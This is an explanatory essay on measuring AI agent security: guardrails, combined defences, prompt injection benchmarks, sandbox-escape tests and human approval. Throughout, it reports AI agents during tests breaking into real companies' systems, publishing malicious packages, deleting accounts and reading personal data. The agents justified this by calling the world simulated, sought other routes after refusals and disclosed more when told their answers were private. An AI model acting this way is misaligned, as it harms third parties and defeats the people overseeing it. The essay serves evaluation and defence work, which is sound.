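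The advisor's effect is harder to interpret. In normal operation with the guardrails on, adding it cut the rate for GPT-5.4-mini from 20.8% to 1.4% but raised it for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33.3% to 43.1%. Lee and colleagues report that, in the logs, the Claude-based advisor approved many requests from impostors that the GPT-based advisor rejected. That may well explain the increase for Claude Haiku 4.5, but the advisor lowered that model's rate by 4.9 to 11.1 points in the other three combinations of scenario and guardrail setting. It also raised GPT-5.4-mini's rate by 16.7 points during the coolant leak with the guardrails off.

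One model plays every role, so changing the model also changes the advisor. The 1.4% and 43.1% therefore come from two teams that had different advisors and shared only the ten guardrails.

The effect of each guardrail is also uncertain. Attempts to hide alarms about the pressuriser, which controls coolant pressure, succeeded 7.8% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 14.1% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues attribute these low rates to a hard-coded lock on alarms, but the lock is an optional guardrail and was off in half the test conditions. Testing this explanation would require comparing the attacks' success rates with the lock on and off.

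### Fresh attacks and replayed ones

In the eight-cell experiment, the attacker wrote new messages for each model and adjusted them to its replies. Overall, attacks succeeded in 23.7% of sessions against GPT-5.4-mini and 37.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues then replayed the attacker's messages from 149 recorded sessions, in the same order, against both models. In this test Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lower rate, at 8.7% compared with 11.4% for GPT-5.4-mini.

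Fresh attacks measure how well a model holds up against an attacker who responds to it. This is closer to what a deployed agent faces, but the result also depends on the attacker's luck with each model. Replay removes that luck by sending every model identical messages, so an evaluator can compare the models session by session. However, the attacker no longer adapts. A message written to follow up one model's answer may make little sense after another's, which probably accounts for some of the drop in both rates.

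The choice of sessions also affects the comparison. The replay set omits the cell with the 1.4% and 43.1% results, and omitting that cell from the fresh attacks would by itself shrink the gap between the models from 14 points to 10. The set also excludes sessions with fewer than three attacker messages. Almost all successful attacks took three messages or fewer, so this filter probably removed many of the most effective ones.

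The recorded attacks also seem to come from the GPT-5.4-mini run. They were selected from 574 sessions, which is the total for one model, and the attacks in the omitted cell had all clearly failed, as nearly all did against GPT-5.4-mini. If the recorded attacks did come from that run, they had adapted to GPT-5.4-mini, which would put that model at a disadvantage in the replay. The reversal rests on 17 successful attacks versus 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fresh attacks are better evidence about which of the two models is easier to attack, though all of these results come from small models in a text-based simulator.

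### Other tests of guardrails that backfire

In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) hid malicious instructions in the descriptions that tell agents how to use a tool. A filter based on Llama Guard, a publicly available safety classifier, was nearly useless against this attack because the malicious steps looked like normal requirements of the tool. The filter lowered the attack success rate for GPT-4o from 99.7% to 84.4% but raised it for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 98.0% to 99.8%. This is a second report of a guardrail backfiring, but the rise was only about three runs in 160, so it is hardly evidence of harm.

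Larger comparisons mostly find that guardrails help every model, but by different amounts. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a guardrail raised the scores of all six models, by between 2.8 points (GPT-5.2 Pro) and 7.7 points (DeepSeek-V3.2). Adding safety instructions to the system prompt was less reliable, particularly for the stronger models. In *INFUSE* (2026), a prompt injection benchmark, a defence lowered attack success for every model, but the balance between security and usefulness varied by model.

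Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give the clearest figures on that balance in *DefenseComposer*. They tested combinations of defences on AgentDojo's tasks with three models. One pair of defences marks the boundaries of outside text with delimiters and limits which tools the agent can use. A heavier set of four marks outside text, cleans it twice with different tools, and checks each proposed tool call. The table gives the attack success rate, and then the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

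| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 13.3%, 80.0% | 12.5%, 77.5% | 0.8%, 82.5% |
| Delimiters and tool limits | 0.4%, 77.5% | 0.4%, 62.5% | 0.0%, 67.5% |
| Four defences | 0.0%, 5.0% | 0.0%, 47.5% | 0.0%, 50.0% |

No combination in the table increases risk, but the benefit varies by model. The delimiters and tool limits reduce risk by about 12 points for Qwen-Max and less than 1 point for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while lowering task completion by 15 points for both. That makes them a poor trade-off for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at least against these attacks. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that strong commercial models often resisted well-known attacks by themselves but could be more vulnerable than weaker open models to sophisticated ones. A guardrail can therefore look worthless or valuable on the same model, depending on the attacks used to test it.

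Defences reported to help some models and harm others often rely on text that the model reads. Liu and colleagues suspect that the filter's instructions interfered with Gemini's tendency to refuse, and Han's warning labels also worked by changing what the model read. Such defences would plausibly vary more between models than a rule that blocks an action outright, but the evidence for actual reversals is weak. *The Injection Paradox* (2026), a study of how injected text affects product recommendations, found that a prompt-level defence shifted results 4 points in the intended direction on Claude Opus and 6 points in the wrong direction on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study ran only 50 trials per condition and does not claim that the defence harmed Sonnet.

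*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) sets aside its own earlier result, in which one prompt defence seemed to protect GPT-4.1-mini but barely help GPT-5.1 while another did the opposite, because the trial logs for that comparison are missing. In later tests with 100 trials per condition, prompt defences cut attack success from 100% to 1% for GPT-4.1-mini and to 0% for GPT-5.1 and two other models. The paper still recommends checking each model separately, which is sensible even if guardrails rarely backfire, because the size of the benefit varies so much.

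### Defences that obstruct each other

A guardrail's effect also depends on the other defences around it. Chen and colleagues tested 65 combinations of one to four defences on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 240 attacks on each. Combining delimiters with CommandSans, which deletes text that looks like a command, cut the attack success rate from 13.3% to 2.1%. Combining delimiters with SecInfer, which checks content by running a model over it, cut it to 4.6%. With all three, the rate was 10.0%, or 24 successful attacks compared with 5 for delimiters and CommandSans alone.

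Chen and colleagues did not trace the cause of that failure, but they traced others. In one task, the agent had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. Spotlighting added a marker to each word to label it as outside text. The markers made the title long enough for CommandSans to inspect, and it deleted "Help" as a command, so the agent wrote only "me". Running CommandSans before Spotlighting solved the problem. In another task, Spotlighting added its marker to a file's ID, so the agent asked for a file that did not exist.

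Such failures can make an agent look secure. The four defences in the table stopped every attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the agent could complete only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks. Chen and colleagues attributed 30 of its 38 failures to interactions between the defences and only 6 to a single defence. A repair that preserved information about where cleaned text came from raised ordinary task completion from 5% to 35%, and still no attack succeeded. When the researchers wrote attacks specifically for the four defences, 8% succeeded, the same rate as against the much lighter pair.

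An interaction can also break an experiment. *The Price of Safety* (2026) combined four defences for an agent's stored memory and found that one, which reorders retrieved memories, could no longer reach the store and failed on every question. The failure caused a crash, so the researchers noticed and fixed it before their reported runs, but they point out that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result.

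Components unrelated to security can also interfere with each other. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five common agent components, including planning, memory and tool use. On a question-answering test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.233 with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five components. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no difference. The study measured only task performance, so it doesn't show how often security defences interfere with each other.

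### Do different models fail on the same attacks?

If models have different weaknesses, one model could guard another. To see whether they do, Lee and colleagues also replayed the 149 recorded sessions against two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5-35B. All four models had similar attack success rates, between 8.7% and 12.1%. Fifty sessions succeeded against at least one model, but none succeeded against all four. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' vulnerabilities hardly overlap.

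That conclusion is too strong, because rates this low would produce little overlap even if the four models failed independently. The published counts are enough to work out how many models each session defeated and compare this with what independence predicts.

| Models defeated | Sessions observed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 94 |
| One | 37 | 46 |
| Two | 11 | 8 |
| Three | 2 | 1 |
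| Four | 0 | 0 |

The failures overlap slightly more than independence predicts. Part of the apparent difference between models may also be luck. Each model faced each session only once, and a model that fails at random in a tenth of sessions would fail in a largely different tenth on a second run. Running the same model through the sessions twice would show how much of the difference is real.

Models probably differ in which attacks they are vulnerable to. Attacks on pressuriser alarms succeeded in 7 of 18 sessions against Gemma but 1 of 18 against GPT-5.4-mini, while impersonating the plant manager succeeded in 1 of 19 against Gemma and 5 of 19 against GPT-5.4-mini. Lee and colleagues calculate that a panel of all four models, each with a veto, would have blocked every successful attack in the replay. They treat this as an upper limit because a real attacker could adapt to the panel. The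 panel might also block a great deal of legitimate work, but the replay did not measure this.

Other studies find that related models do share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlations between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared the defects that reviewing models found in the same material. Two reviews by the same model overlapped by 52%, and reviews by different models overlapped by 37% to 46%. Using a different model for the second review therefore helps, but only modestly.

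The benefit can be even smaller when measured by how many errors both models miss. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge factual claims. In one test, which read each model's verdict from its internal activations, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. But both models accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time within families and 8.9% across them. When the activations were read a different way, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

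The covariance formula from the previous section explains why. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. Both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time if the correlation between their errors is 0.36, and 8.2% of the time if it is 0.26. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting each model's error rate to 15% lowers this to 6.8%. A more accurate guard from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from a different family.

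Diversity among judge models seems to matter more against attacks than for checking factual claims, because an attacker can look for text that fools a particular kind of model. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) attacked committees of judge models and found that those with mixed architectures were significantly harder to fool than those with a single architecture. Preliminary experiments in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggest the same. Yang's comparison of judges from different companies found little gain, but it did not include an adaptive attacker.

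Evaluators often use the agent's own model as its guard. *ARGUS* (2026), for example, runs both the agent and its defence on GPT-4o-mini and argues that this does not make the evaluation circular. The argument is reasonable, because a guard with different instructions can catch an action that the same model has just proposed. But it may still miss more than a guard built on another model would. The Claude-based advisor that approved impostors' requests may be an example, but NRT-Bench never paired an advisor with operators running on a different model. Swapping advisors between the two models' teams and replaying the same attacks would show whether the advisor was worse overall or shared its operators' weaknesses.

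## How does the agent treat its sandbox and the people who oversee it?

A guardrail's value varies between models partly because models respond to it differently. In Han's experiment, models often looked for another route after the harness had blocked them. Agents also respond to sandboxes and human reviewers, so an evaluator can learn about an agent by watching how it treats them. An agent may respect a limit by working within it and reporting when a task needs something it doesn't have. It may test the limit by trying to get past it. Or it may rely on the limit and act carelessly because it assumes that nothing it does in a sandbox can hurt anyone.

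Suppose the email assistant's sandbox blocks its access to the user's private files. One assistant summarises the messages and stops. Another tries to open the private files because they might improve the summary, and the sandbox blocks it. Neither does any harm, but the second would have read the files if the sandbox had been set up badly. The attempt should therefore count against the second assistant, even though the whole-system result is perfect.

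In 2026, several AI developers found out by accident what their agents do when a sandbox doesn't hold.

### Four tests that reached the real internet

On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests. The company's alignment assessment in September added a fourth. All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, where a model must break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. The prompts also didn't say which systems were off limits. The models had their usual safety training but ran without the safeguards of the released products.

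| Model | What it did | How it explained the real systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | The internet was a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target had shut down | The internet was a sealed copy, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
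| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took user data from a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and deleted an account | The company was real but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's computer and read one person's personal information | The computer was part of the exercise |

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that the internet it was using was real. When it tried to register with PyPI, the public registry for Python software, it noticed bot protection that "smells like the REAL internet" and wrote that a real upload would be an attack and not okay. One step later, it concluded that the internet was probably simulated. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors.

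Anthropic later showed each tool output from that run, without context, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly labelled new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% and 31%, covering only the period when it was debating whether the internet was real. Both models could evidently interpret the evidence, but they interpreted it differently when they had a task to finish.

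In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote. It also found that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It found no evidence that they had tried to hide anything or had pursued a goal beyond the assigned task.

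The environment failed in all four cases, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented them. But a careful agent in the same environment would have stopped, so the agents failed too. These cases resemble the 26 attacks in the invented example that either protection could stop, where no experiment could show how to divide the credit. Still, the environment explains some of the agents' behavior. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abort the exercise when it lost its target, but a misconfiguration had disabled the abort command. It tried to give up seven more times. The environment is responsible for much of that failure, although a broken command doesn't excuse breaking into a stranger's computer. The false statement in Mythos 5's prompt explains why the model first took the internet for a simulation, but not why it held on to this view for some 1,800 more actions.

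OpenAI's case was different because its models broke out of an isolated test environment themselves, through a previously unknown flaw. They then got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) notes that, by OpenAI's preliminary account, the models were looking for information that would let them cheat on the test, while Anthropic's models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

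Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a further incident in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access. A misconfigured sandbox therefore can't explain the incident.

### Does it matter whether the agent thinks the world is real?

If agents behave worse when they believe they are in a simulation, part of the measured risk comes from the test itself. Anthropic examined this by editing the evidence the models saw and rerunning them from chosen points in the recorded incidents, and the results differed for each model.

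Evidence that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote much more than what it did. When evidence was added at the point where the model was about to commit to the malicious package, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. Only an outright statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of reruns.

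The internal research model's behaviour depended more on whether it believed the situation was real. In the original run it stopped when it recognised a real company, but this was partly luck, since it stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one, and it always stopped when Anthropic inserted a sentence into its reasoning asserting that the situation was real.

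Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real. Adding a record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed how often the model acted against the site, from 69% of reruns to 67%. A notice on the site prohibiting access cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all the remaining actions were reading rather than changing anything. A note from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 seems to have taken permission into account when told it had none, but it rarely considered the question on its own.

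These reruns begin after a model has spent hours on the task, and that alone seems to affect its behavior. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped immediately in 90% of cases if the reminder was the last thing in its context, and in 40% if it had taken three more turns since. A test of a few steps that starts with a clean context would miss this effect and would probably make the model look better than it is on long tasks.

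Anthropic also built new exercises in which the only solution was out of scope and the internet was simulated. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. The harmful acts included breaking into a third party's system and deceiving a person. In every harmful run, the model had treated the situation as fake in some way. Usually it called the whole environment a simulation, but in 24% of Mythos 5's harmful runs it treated the infrastructure as real and the people it met as bots or actors.

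This doesn't prove that the belief caused the harmful action, because a model may adopt the belief after choosing the action. The models were also right that the company was imaginary. Attacking it hurt nobody, so the rates may overstate how often these models would attack a real one. Anthropic adds that its automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour.

Mythos 5 did not reliably tell when it was in a simulation, which weakens the defence that "it was only a simulation". Anthropic suspects that training contributed to this, since many training environments are simulations and models may learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In one training task, Mythos 5 considered that paying for a ticket with a colleague's card might be financial misuse, but went ahead because it believed, correctly, that it was in a sandbox. This is the clearest example of an agent relying on its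 containment, and an evaluator who scored only the consequences would have recorded no harm.

A model that recognises a test may also behave better because it knows someone is watching, which can bias the result in the other direction. Sandboxes may reveal more than their builders intend. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, an OpenClaw agent inside a sandbox identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent research, despite initial countermeasures. This is a reason to measure whether a model knows it is being tested as well as how it behaves. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this for AISI with four models working as research assistants in a simulated AI lab. They tested whether the models would sabotage safety research, and separately examined how able and how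 inclined the models were to distinguish evaluation from deployment.

### A sandbox with a way out

The incidents were too few and too different to compare models. In November, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described a test that Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before release. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something outside the sandbox that would help the model finish the task.

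Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports that the test has 26 kinds of sandbox and more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, so every model faces the same ones. The bait may be a credential, a file or an imitation of an internet service. Nothing in the task gives the model permission to leave the sandbox, though some scenarios add a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, reports for the Chinese news site DoNews that a second, properly secured sandbox surrounds the weak one.

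Siren separates three things that a simple count of escapes would combine: reaching outside the sandbox, using what is there, and using it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows, which Anthropic calls misaligned use. The results below are from tests without product safeguards.

| | Reached outside | Misaligned use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models | 21% to 32% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
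| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not reported in the coverage | 12.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not reported in the coverage | 25.8% |

O'Rahilly and Kaviani summarize the first range as "a fifth to a third". Headlines about escapes in 32% of scenarios therefore refer to the highest rate among the newest models, in sandboxes built to be escapable. According to 杨, Anthropic warns against treating any of these figures as the risk in real use.

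Every attempt to reach outside the sandbox is a failure if the operator meant it as a strict limit, but the misaligned use column is a fairer measure of the model's judgement if the limit was vague. Vague instructions do seem to cause many of these attempts. Some prompts gave the model wide control of its computer, or asked for an exhaustive search and a list of every place it had looked. Faisal reports that removing such text lowered the rate of attempts by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models, while removing the deadlines and warnings lowered it by at most 6.

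Clear rules in the system prompt made models reach outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. The prompt named the type of sandbox and listed six rules, including one to stop and say so when the task needed something the model didn't have. O'Rahilly and Kaviani's summary confirms the 96% figure. The newest models' rate had been 21% or more, and 杨 reports that it fell to about 2% or less. That is a cut of at least roughly 90%, so the 68% figure most likely belongs to one of the two older models.

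The rules come from a prompt that an operator has to write, so a score of 2% describes the trained model and the prompt together. A company that leaves the rules out should expect a rate closer to 21% to 32%. But the rules work only because the model is inclined to follow them, which is why the same rules helped some models more than others. An evaluator should report both rates, since the higher one shows what the model does by default and the lower one shows whether it obeys a clear limit.

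This result also bears on whether an agent becomes careless when it knows it is contained. With the improved prompt, which told the models they were in a sandbox, they crossed its boundary far less often. That is mildly reassuring, but the same prompt also contained the rules, so the two effects can't be separated. Testing the description alone would show whether knowing about the sandbox reduces crossings, has no effect, or increases them by less than the rules reduce them.

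A model's score in one such test is a poor guide to its score in another. In September, Anthropic gave models software tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5.1 attempted to cross the boundary in 0% of runs, yet in Siren it went on to misaligned use in 12.7% of scenarios. (Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to attempt an escape in the September test, but its chart shows a higher rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 70%, than for Mythos 5, at 59%.) Even a perfect score may therefore mean only that the test didn't include the kind of situation in which the model misbehaves.

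### Boundary crossings in ordinary work

Attempts to cross boundaries are much rarer in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that internal monitoring caught occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. Together these made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

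The card calls this rate comparable to that of Mythos 5, but in the harder September test, Opus 5 attempted to cross the sandbox boundary in 15% of runs and Mythos 5 in 59%. Monitoring of ordinary work didn't show this difference, probably because most work never presents an obstacle that an agent would be tempted to get around. The monitoring rate is also measured per completion, while the test rate is measured per run. A single task can involve hundreds of completions, so a model that crossed a boundary in one task in a hundred could still have a tiny rate per completion.

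A more informative denominator would be the number of times the agent met a limit. Blocked requests give a rough count, but some are innocent, because agents often learn that a network is closed only when a connection fails. Honeytokens are less ambiguous. They are fake credentials or files that no legitimate task requires, so any use of one is a sign that the agent has gone too far. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) combines them with hooks into the model's inference, the process that generates its output, to detect and stop agents that exceed their scope or leave their sandboxes. If a hook stops the agent, the system as a whole has succeeded, but the log still contains a failure by the agent.

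### What a human approval depends on

A sandbox treats an action the same way however the agent presents it. A human reviewer often has little to go on except what the agent presents, so approval is a joint defence. For a harmful action that needs approval,

P(approval stops it) = P(agent asks) × P(reviewer refuses | agent asks) × P(agent accepts | reviewer refuses).

Suppose an agent asks for approval before 90% of harmful actions, the reviewer refuses 80% of those requests, and the agent accepts 95% of the refusals. Approval then stops 68% of the harmful actions. If the reviewer is tired and refuses only 40% of the requests, approval stops only 34%. The agent behaves the same way in both cases, but an evaluator who measured only the harm would conclude that the agent had become about twice as dangerous. Even a reviewer who refused every one of these requests would stop only 86% of the harmful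 actions, because the agent sometimes doesn't ask or doesn't accept the refusal.

The first factor comes partly from training. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained two versions. One practised on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other was trained without these tasks and was also penalised for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and it became Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers leaving the tasks out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually poor conduct. It doesn't say how much the penalty on questions mattered, but an agent that has learned to ask fewer questions gives its reviewer fewer chances to intervene.

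Agents also need a legitimate way to report a problem or stop. In Siren, a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox lowered the rate at which agents reached outside it by 7 to 33 points, according to Faisal. Anthropic reran the internal research model's incident and gave the model a command for ending a broken task without penalty. From the point where its target had disappeared, the model used the command within four turns every time. Some of the difference in restraint between tests may therefore come from whether the agent had such an option.

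The middle factor depends on the reviewer's attention and on whether the agent describes the action truthfully. A test of an automated reviewer provides good evidence of this. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 incident through a monitor that reads transcripts after the fact, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model's written reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

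Hiding an agent's explanations from its reviewer can also make harm harder to catch. The monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because the model had noticed and written down the harm it was doing. When the monitor was given only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, it flagged nothing. The accuracy of an agent's account is worth measuring separately, because a reviewer may need that account to catch harm but can be misled if it is wrong.

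An agent's accuracy may also depend on who it expects to read its answers. When Anthropic interrupted Mythos 5 to ask whether its actions could do real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time. This rose to 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read. The effect is modest, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of being dishonest. But the effect is bad for human oversight, which depends on the agent being most forthcoming with the people who can stop it.

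### What happens after a refusal

Auto mode, which uses a classifier in place of a human approver in Claude Code, gives some evidence on the last factor. Anthropic ran the classifier on the three incidents it had disclosed in July, then continued some of the runs from the point where the classifier blocked them.

| | Actions that auto mode would have denied | What the model usually did next |
|---|---|---|
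| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Tried a similar action and met another block |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Gave up the attack on the real company but kept looking around |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely tried to continue the attack |

The reviewer, auto mode, tended to deny more actions when the model was less willing to accept refusal. It denied the most in the run of the model that accepted refusal least, and very few in the run of a model that mostly accepted it. Blocking more of the second model's actions would probably have stopped the attack early. Anthropic thinks auto mode may have denied so few because the run looked like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode's instructions told it not to block. There were few continuations, so the last column is only a rough guide.

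After three denials in a row, auto mode asks the user what to do. Anthropic considers it unlikely that the attacks could have continued without the user's knowledge. That seems right, but a user who knows about an action may still approve it.

*AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails* (Cross, 2026) reports that in Siren, auto mode blocked the first command that read or fetched restricted material in 96% to 100% of the misaligned-use cases. These were replays of recorded runs, so they measure only the judge and can't show whether an agent would have found another way. When Anthropic ran the clear rules, the reporting tool and auto mode together, models reached outside in at most 3.7% of scenarios, and misaligned use fell to zero for five of the six models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. This is an excellent result for the whole system, but it is very weak evidence of how the six models differ.

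### Tired reviewers and experienced ones

The 93% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code is weak evidence of carelessness by itself, but Anthropic says users began to tire of the prompts within weeks of launch. It responded with a sandbox in which the agent could work without asking, which cut the prompts by 84%.

The sandbox may therefore improve human review as well as limit damage, because people have more attention for each remaining request. This would be a helpful interaction between two external defences. But the fall in prompts doesn't prove that users refuse more of the bad requests. The remaining requests are also different, since they concern actions that the sandbox doesn't already allow, and the 93% approval rate may not apply to them.

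Anthropic found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be watching the whole task instead of judging each step, so their higher approval rate doesn't necessarily mean they are careless. This kind of supervision works only if the user notices when the agent drifts, which Anthropic expects to become harder as agents write more complicated commands and work in groups.

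Some users can't judge an agent's request even when they pay close attention. Claude Code's users are mostly developers who can read the commands they approve. Anthropic didn't expect the same of people who use Claude Cowork for office work, so it gave that product a fixed boundary that doesn't depend on the user's expertise. An agent that makes the same honest requests could get a much better result with developers than with office workers.

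### Separate scores for agent and reviewer

The substitution method from BARBICAN suggests a way to measure the two sides separately. An evaluator can replace the human reviewer with a scripted one that always gives the same answer, whereas removing the reviewer would leave it unclear what happens to a request. If the scripted reviewer always approves, only the agent's own restraint can stop it. Liao and colleagues did this when they gave Operator permission every time. If the reviewer always refuses, the evaluator can see whether the agent accepts the decision. Ordinary logs contain few refusals because people approve nearly everything.

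To score the reviewers, the evaluator must hold the agent fixed. The evaluator can show them a recorded set of requests, mostly harmless with a few harmful ones, and count how many harmful requests they approve and how many harmless ones they reject.

| What to measure | What to hold fixed | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent asks | A reviewer who always approves | Share of actions needing approval for which it asked first |
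| Whether it describes the action truthfully | A reviewer who always approves | Share of requests that match what it then did |
| Whether it accepts refusal | A reviewer who always refuses | Share of refusals after which it did not seek the same result another way |
| Whether the reviewer notices | A recorded set of requests | Share of harmful requests refused, and of harmless ones approved |

The recorded requests should appear at different points in a long session, because a reviewer who catches nine out of ten harmful requests at the start may catch far fewer after two hundred prompts. Giving some reviewers the agent's explanation and others only the proposed action would show how much the explanation sways them, as it swayed Anthropic's monitor.

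An agent may work out that the scripted reviewers approve every request, or refuse every request, and change its behaviour accordingly. Mixing approvals and refusals and keeping sessions short would make this less likely, but short sessions would also miss the kind of persistence that Mythos 5 showed after hours of work. It would be sensible to run at least some long sessions in which the reviewer refuses late, when the agent has done a lot of work on the task and has the most reason to look for a way around the refusal.

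## Why measure the agent if outside defences are more dependable?

An agent that looks for a way around a refusal can do harm only if it finds one. Many security researchers therefore favour barriers that hold however the agent behaves. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Separate software, called a reference monitor, checks each action the model requests against a written policy and rejects anything the policy forbids. The protection should then hold for any model, even one an attacker has hijacked.

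On this view, "a prohibited action blocked before execution is not a security violation", so a blocked failure counts as a success. Christodorescu and colleagues also point out that engineers can check a written policy against a specification, while a model can only be tested on the attacks someone thought to try. Narrowing the policy never permits something it used to forbid, whereas retraining a model may lead it to do things it used to refuse.

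### Learned defences on both sides of the boundary

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) showed that the published test results for many defences were poor evidence of their security. The researchers attacked 12 defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a contest with more than 500 people, and most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. One model trained to resist prompt injection let through 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but 96% of the adapted ones. In the cases where the researchers compared people with automated search, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the people, collectively, succeeded every time.

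Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite this study as evidence that protections within the model give no guarantee. That is true, but only three of the 12 defences relied on training the model, while three changed the prompt and six were detectors or similar checks outside the model. The study is therefore evidence against learned defences both inside and outside the model, and moving a classifier outside the agent does not make it dependable. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

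The attackers had large computing budgets and sometimes saw the detectors' scores, so the 90% figure doesn't describe ordinary attackers. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5 resist attacks much better, although a persistent automated attacker still succeeded in about a third of the coding scenarios when Opus 5 ran without safeguards. Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that even a 99% detection rate is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

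### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, is a clear example of a design that does not rely on the model to resist attacks. It splits the agent's work between two models and puts ordinary software in charge of the tools. CaMeL builds on an earlier two-model proposal by Willison, who explains the design with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

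The first model, the planner, sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but never the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder to that address.

An interpreter then runs the program. When the program needs information from the email, the interpreter passes the text to a second model, the reader, which has no tools and can only return the type of value the program requires, in this case an email address. If the email contains instructions to forward the user's private files, the reader cannot carry them out, even if they influence its output. The planner never sees the instructions, and the program has no forwarding step.

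The attacker could still trick the reader into returning the wrong address, so that the reminder goes to the attacker. To prevent this, the interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the last step, a policy check before each tool call, uses these labels. The address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted, as does anything the program computes from it. A policy might allow the agent to send mail only to trusted recipients, and the system could ask the user about anyone else.

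A whole-system test of CaMeL therefore reveals almost nothing about whether the model would obey an attacker if it had tools.

### What CaMeL costs

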